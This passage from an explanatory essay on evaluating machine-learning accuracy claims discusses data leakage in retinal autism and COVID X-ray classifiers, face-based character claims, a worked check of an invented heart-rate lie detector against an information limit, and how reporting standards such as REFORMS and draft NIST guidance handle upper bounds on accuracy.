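Kim and colleagues also tried to separate severe from milder autism. This task came close to a control for the source of the photographs, because it used only the autistic participants, who had all come through the same department in the same seven months. The AUROC was 0.74 when a trained professional had assessed severity, and 0.44, slightly worse than chance, when severity came from a questionnaire that caregivers usually fill in. Kim and colleagues suggest that the professional's assessment is more accurate. The drop from the score for detecting autism is what an evaluator would expect if the source of the photographs had supplied most of that score. It doesn't prove that there was a leak, because severity may also be harder to see than autism itself.

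An earlier study with a similar design, *A machine learning approach for retinal images analysis* (Lai, Lee and colleagues, 2020), reported an AUROC of 0.974 for distinguishing 23 autistic participants from 23 others of the same age and sex. The autistic participants came from three special schools in Hong Kong that also teach pupils with intellectual disabilities, and the others came from an optometry clinic. All the images were taken with one model of camera, so the classifier could not have relied on differences between camera models. But a classifier that detected intellectual disability, or the difference between clinic patients and other children, could have scored just as well.

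Published measurements gave reason to doubt the AUROC of 0.999. In Lai and colleagues' data, the optic disc was about 0.65 standard deviations wider in the autistic group, which alone gives an AUROC of about 0.68. That score requires a separation of about 4.4 standard deviations. Many small differences can add up to a large one, so this doesn't rule out an AUROC of 0.999, but none of the measurements in that study came close to explaining it.

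Errors in the diagnoses could also have limited the classifier's accuracy. Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour, and some diagnoses are wrong. If 2% of the study's labels were wrong at random, a test set of 15% of the participants, or about 144 people, would have about a 5% chance of containing no wrong labels. To score perfectly on a test set with wrong labels, a classifier would have to reproduce the errors. The eyes themselves contain no information about random errors, but a classifier could reproduce them from a trace of the department that supplied each photograph, if the labels always matched the department. An evaluator could have set a firm limit by asking a second clinician to repeat some of the diagnoses.

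Kim and colleagues list the use of a single hospital as a limitation, but say it helped keep the photographic settings constant. That is true only if the two departments used the same equipment in the same way throughout the 15 years. A better test would be to photograph new children with and without autism in the same room during the same months. Until someone does this, the second premise is the weakest part of the claim, and the score of 1.00 is poor evidence that autism can be detected from the retina.

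### COVID-19 from chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained classifiers to recognise the disease in chest X-rays and reported nearly perfect scores. Few hospitals had many X-rays of infected patients, so researchers often combined X-rays of infected patients from one source with older X-rays of other people from another.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built classifiers in the same way to see what they learned. The classifiers' AUROC was close to 1 on new images from the same sources, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. They often relied on parts of the image outside the lungs, such as the corner letters marking left or right. By contrast, the race classifiers described earlier kept an AUROC of at least 0.91 in other hospitals.

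Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) examined 62 studies in detail for *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* and judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use. Some teams had taken their healthy or pneumonia images from a collection of children aged one to five, while their COVID-19 patients were adults, so a classifier could score well by telling children from adults.

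Patients also differ between hospitals, so the drop alone doesn't prove leakage. An AUROC above 0.7 in a new hospital may reflect some real signal. But a doctor who bought such a system would get the lower score. The first premise failed along with the second, because the advertised figure was measured on a mixture of image collections, not on the patients of any hospital.

Here too, nobody could have worked out the limit in advance. Doctors knew that some infected people have X-rays that look normal to them, but that didn't limit what a program could detect. Testing the classifier at another hospital exposed the problem at once, without any theory.

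### Character and job fitness

According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Face Value* (2025), start-ups still promise that AI can tell from a face whether someone is a terrorist, a criminal, gay or a good fit for a job. Such promises come without a score, population or test data, so an evaluator has nothing to compare with an information limit. The first step is to ask the company for these details, and then for the source of the photographs used for each label.

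The article from McGill University describes a study that sorted faces into groups such as "autistic", "drug addict" and "normal". The "normal" faces were studio photographs of models, while the "drug addict" faces were mugshots, including one of the golfer Tiger Woods.

Photographs that people choose themselves also contain social signals that have little to do with character. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study in which people guessed social class correctly about 57% of the time from dating photographs, but 51.5% of the time from photographs taken under standard conditions. An employer who runs applicants' own pictures through a classifier may therefore favor applicants who have money or a good photographer.

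Of the cases in this section, only personality lets an evaluator state a limit before seeing any classifier, because the label usually comes from a questionnaire and people's answers vary from one sitting to the next. Suppose the label is whether a person scores above average on extraversion, scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between two sittings by the same person is 0.8. The two sittings then put about 20% of people on different sides of the average. By the formula for repeated labels, the Bayes error is at least 11%, provided the photograph reveals nothing about the person's mood on the day of the test. A company that claimed to predict the questionnaire's result from a face with 95% accuracy would be wrong about either its accuracy or the information its system receives.

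## Checking a claim step by step

The steps below check a claim from an invented example, in which a company advertises a product that detects lying from ten seconds of heart-rate data and reports 97% accuracy on 400 people. The heart-rate studies cited in the steps are real.

### Step 1: write the claim out in full

The advertisement leaves out most of what an evaluator needs. "Heart-rate data" could mean one average over ten seconds or the time of every beat. The 400 people could be students who lied because an experimenter told them to, or suspects in police interviews. The advertisement also doesn't give the share who lied. If only 12 of the 400 did, a product that always answers "truthful" would be right 97% of the time.

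Suppose the company supplies the missing details. The input is the time of each heartbeat in the ten seconds after a question, and the label is whether the person's answer was a lie. The 400 people were paid volunteers who answered one question each. As the experimenter instructed, 200 lied and 200 told the truth. The product had no earlier data on them and classified 388 of the answers correctly.

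The claim now covers volunteers who lie on instruction. A police force would need a different test, because an honest suspect may also be frightened. People detect lies correctly only about 54% of the time, according to *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements*, but that is no reason to reject the claim, since classifiers can tell a patient's race from X-rays when radiologists can't.

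### Step 2: list what else the system could know

The evaluator next checks how each recording was made and what other information came with it. The file might contain the time of the session, the number of the wristband or an earlier recording of the same person. The stated input can also carry some of this information. If the experimenter tested all the liars in the afternoon, and hearts beat at a different rate then, the heartbeats would help to identify the liars even if lying had no effect on heart rate.

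*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of an input that stood in for the answer. The US company Epic supplied hospitals with a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed the patient antibiotics, which usually happens after a sepsis diagnosis.

A published lie detector shows why the evaluator should also ask about earlier recordings of the person being judged. In *LieRHRV system for remote lie detection using heart rate variability parameters*, Davoodi, Aspis and colleagues (2024) detected lies by 39 volunteers from small changes in the time between heartbeats. Accuracy was 83.3% with an electrocardiogram (electrodes on the skin), 87.3% with an optical pulse sensor and 91.7% with a video of the face. But they trained and tested the classifier on recordings from the same person, so it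 had already learned from that person's labelled lies, and the scores don't show that it would work on a stranger.

The order of the three scores is also odd. An electrocardiogram records the heartbeat most directly, and only a third of the measures taken from video matched those from the electrocardiogram. If the video carried information about lying only through the heartbeats, then by the data processing inequality its limit could not exceed the limit for an exact record of the beats. The scores are consistent with this, because a trained classifier can fall well short of the limit and the recordings differed (a naive baseline scored 58% on the electrocardiograms and 67% on the videos). An evaluator would still want to check whether something else in the videos, such as head movement, had affected the measures.

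### Step 3: choose a limit

The right method depends on what the evaluator knows.

| What the evaluator knows | How to get a limit | Use against the invented lie detector |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument's measurement error | Compare the error with the difference between the groups | Little, because hearts vary far more than a good sensor errs |
| How far apart published studies found the groups | Convert the separation into an accuracy and an AUROC | Good, if its assumptions hold |
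| The distribution of the whole input in each group, or a large labelled sample | Calculate or estimate the total variation distance or the Bayes error | Little, because 400 cases are too few for a dozen heartbeats each |
| How many bits the input carries about one of many labels | Fano's inequality | Little, because there are only two labels |
| A second independent label for each case | Convert the rate of disagreement | None, because the experimenter decided who lied and a second label would match the first |

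Suppose published studies have found that the average heart rates of liars and truth-tellers are 0.5 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best rule based on average heart rate is right about 60% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.64. An accuracy of 97% requires a separation of 3.76 standard deviations. The squares of the separations add up for independent measurements, so the product would need (3.76/0.5)², or about 57, independent measurements as good as average heart rate, but ten seconds contain only about twelve heartbeats.

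Before using a published effect size, the evaluator has to check how the researchers calculated it. In *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity*, Orthey, Tsuyama and colleagues (2026) measured 28 people aged 62 to 80 during a concealed information test, in which an examiner presents several possible answers and looks for a stronger bodily response to the correct one. Each person took the test twice, once while hiding the number on a card they had drawn and once without knowing the number. For the ten seconds after each answer, the reported effect size was 0.65, which is the average difference between each person's two results divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

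A product that measures each person only once has no second result to compare with the first, so its separation is the same average difference divided by the spread among people within each condition, which gives 0.83. This is consistent with the AUROC of 0.73 that Orthey and colleagues report, whereas a separation of 0.65 would give an AUROC of only 0.68.

### Step 4: test the system without the signal

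The company could have used the wristband to record its volunteers' heartbeats before the experimenter told them whether to lie. If a coin toss decided who would lie, these recordings could not reflect the decision. A classifier trained and tested on them should be right half the time, and a score of 80% would mean the groups differed in some other way.

The evaluator can also train a simple classifier on only the time of day, the wristband number and the volunteer's age. If it scores close to 97%, the company's score is not evidence of lie detection.

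If the company keeps its data private, the evaluator can't run either control but can still run a blind test. For a claim this strong, an afternoon of testing can be more informative than a long argument about the limit. The evaluator recruits 20 new volunteers, tosses a coin to decide whether each one lies, and sends the company only the times of their heartbeats. A product with 97% accuracy would get at least 17 right 99.7% of the time, while one with 60% accuracy would do so only 1.6% of the time.

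### Step 5: compare the score with the limit

With a limit of 60% and 400 people, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the reported score is 15 standard errors above the limit. Even if the company had recorded 40 people ten times each, and the evaluator counted them as 40 independent cases, the excess would be almost five standard errors.

If the published studies are consistent with any separation from 0.3 to 0.7, the limit could be anywhere from 56% to 64%, which doesn't change the conclusion here.

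Sampling error matters more when the score is close to the limit. Suppose the product claims to detect false statements instead of lies. Half of the statements are false, and one in ten of those is an honest mistake. A person who believes what they say should have the same heartbeat as someone telling the truth, so no rule based on heartbeat can tell these mistakes from true statements. The mistakes are 5% of all cases, so the limit is 95%. A system at this limit would get 388 or more of 400 right about 3.6% of the time, so the score of 97% would be suspicious but not conclusive. The same score on 2,000 people would be about four standard errors above the limit.

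### Step 6: give a verdict

An evaluator can reach one of three verdicts.

- **Impossible:** the score is above a limit that holds for every rule on the stated input and population, by more than sampling error. Some part of the claim is then false as written, though the company may have made an honest mistake.
- **Unsupported:** the evidence doesn't establish the score, but nobody has shown that it is out of reach.
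- **Consistent with the limit:** the score is below the limit, or above it by no more than sampling error. It may still be wrong, since label leakage can also produce a modest score.

The lie detector's 97% would be impossible if the limit for the whole input were 60%. But the 60% applies to one measurement, average heart rate, and the company has three reasonable objections to extending it to the whole input.

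#### The published effect may describe a poor summary of the signal

Orthey and colleagues found that the standard summary of the ten-second window separated the two conditions by only about 0.40. When they subtracted each person's heart rate in the second before the answer, the separation rose to 0.83, and the best possible accuracy, assuming bell curves, rose from 58% to 66%. They chose this correction after looking at the data, so the gain may be partly luck.

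The invented product doesn't receive data from the second before the question, so it couldn't make the same correction. It would also have far less data than Orthey and colleagues, who combined 25 responses per person, recorded over about nine minutes.

Studies of younger people give similar figures. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* cites an analysis of many laboratory studies that found average effects of 0.89 for heart rate, 1.11 for breathing and 1.55 for skin conductance, which rises with sweating. If 0.89 is a separation between groups, heart rate alone allows 67% accuracy, and reaching 97% would take 18 independent measurements instead of 57. All three signals together, if independent, would allow 85% accuracy.

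A better summary can therefore raise the limit, so the evaluator can't conclude from one published effect that 97% is impossible. The claim is instead "unsupported", because the known summaries still fall far short of 97%.

#### The groups may not follow bell curves

Without an assumption about the shape of the distributions, a separation of 0.5 does not limit a classifier's accuracy. Suppose 16 of every 17 liars have a heart rate just above 70 beats per minute and the other has 104. Among truth-tellers, 16 of every 17 are just below 70 and the other has 36. The averages are 72 and 68, the standard deviation in each group is 8, and the separation is 0.5. Yet a rule that flags everyone above 70 as a liar is always right.

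No real population looks like this, and the shape would be obvious in a chart of the published data. An evaluator who has the individual measurements can check the shape of the distribution and estimate the limit for average heart rate directly. An evaluator who has only the reported effect size can conclude only that the claim is unsupported.

A more realistic departure from the bell curve is that some liars react strongly and others not at all. If a fifth of them have an unmistakable reaction and the rest look like truth-tellers, accuracy can be at most 60%. To reach 97%, about 94% of liars would need an unmistakable reaction, and earlier researchers would probably have noticed such a common reaction.

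#### The system may use a feature that nobody has measured

The company can point out that a neural network identified patients' sex from retinal photographs before eye doctors knew of any difference. Perhaps the pattern of beats also contains a difference nobody has noticed. If each of the eleven intervals between twelve beats had an independent separation of 0.5, the limit would be about 80%. The real limit could be higher, because a single interval could be more informative than the average, and dependence between measurements can help as well as hurt. For example, Orthey and colleagues subtracted the earlier heart rate because the response to one answer could still be fading when the next answer came. That would shift the readings both before and after the new answer, so the difference between them can be more informative than the later reading alone.

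Calculations using the known features cannot rule out an unknown one, but the evaluator can ask for a blind test as evidence that it exists. If the product gets 19 of 20 new volunteers right, 60% was not the limit for this input. If it gets 12 right, the company has to explain its figure of 388.

The verdict therefore depends on the exact claim:

| Claim | What the evaluator knows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
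| 97% on 400 people, from average heart rate alone | The individual data show two bell curves 0.5 apart, so the limit is 60% | Impossible |
| 97% on 400 people, from the time of every beat | Only that average heart rate has a separation of 0.5 | Unsupported |
| 62% on 400 people, from average heart rate alone | The limit is 60%, and the excess is less than one standard error | Consistent with the limit |

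The number of people tested also matters. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* describes a lie detector for remote job interviews that used pulse rate, among other signals, and had high accuracy on four participants. That result would be weak evidence about anyone else, even without a calculated information limit.

### What reporting standards require

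Several existing standards would have made the invented claim easier to check. Kapoor and colleagues' REFORMS checklist for science that relies on machine learning has 32 items, which 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. Researchers who fill it in have to name their population, define the outcome, justify their baselines, report uncertainty and list the settings in which they don't expect their findings to hold. They also have to explain how they dealt with dependent cases, which would have drawn attention to the within-person training in Davoodi and colleagues' study.

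None of the 32 items calls for the best score that any system could reach. The item on baselines comes closest, but a baseline is the score a simpler method achieves, so it gives only a minimum for comparison.

Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets, which are meant to help researchers rule out leakage, have no place for a limit either. However, in the preprint that introduced the sheets, Kapoor and Narayanan separately recommend that scientists find upper bounds on accuracy where possible, stop trying to improve a model that has reached the bound, and be more sceptical of results that exceed it.

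Official guidance from 2026 mostly concerns language models, so much of it wouldn't apply to a heart-rate classifier. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring, consider human or AI baselines, check for contamination, report uncertainty and keep the data for tuning separate from the data for the final score. The document's rule of thumb is to reserve 20–30% of the cases for the final score, which would be 80 to 120 of the lie detector's 400 people. The "upper bound" it mentions is the best that a particular model can do with good prompts, not a limit set by the input. The document doesn't cover how to interpret results.

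In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which it describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft advises evaluators to document their objectives, give confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark measures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft practice by practice. Its main request is for reliability tests, such as running every task several times. Neither Smith's summary nor the Princeton comment mentions a practice of stating the best achievable score.

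A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers ordinary machine-learning models too, so it could apply to the lie detector. It offers organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. They could include an information limit, but NIST's description of the method doesn't mention one.

Requiring developers to state the limit would add one item to any of these forms. They would give the best score possible from the stated input and explain how they got it, or write "unknown". For the invented lie detector, they would write about 60% if the input is average heart rate and the bell curves hold, and "unknown" if the input is the time of every beat.
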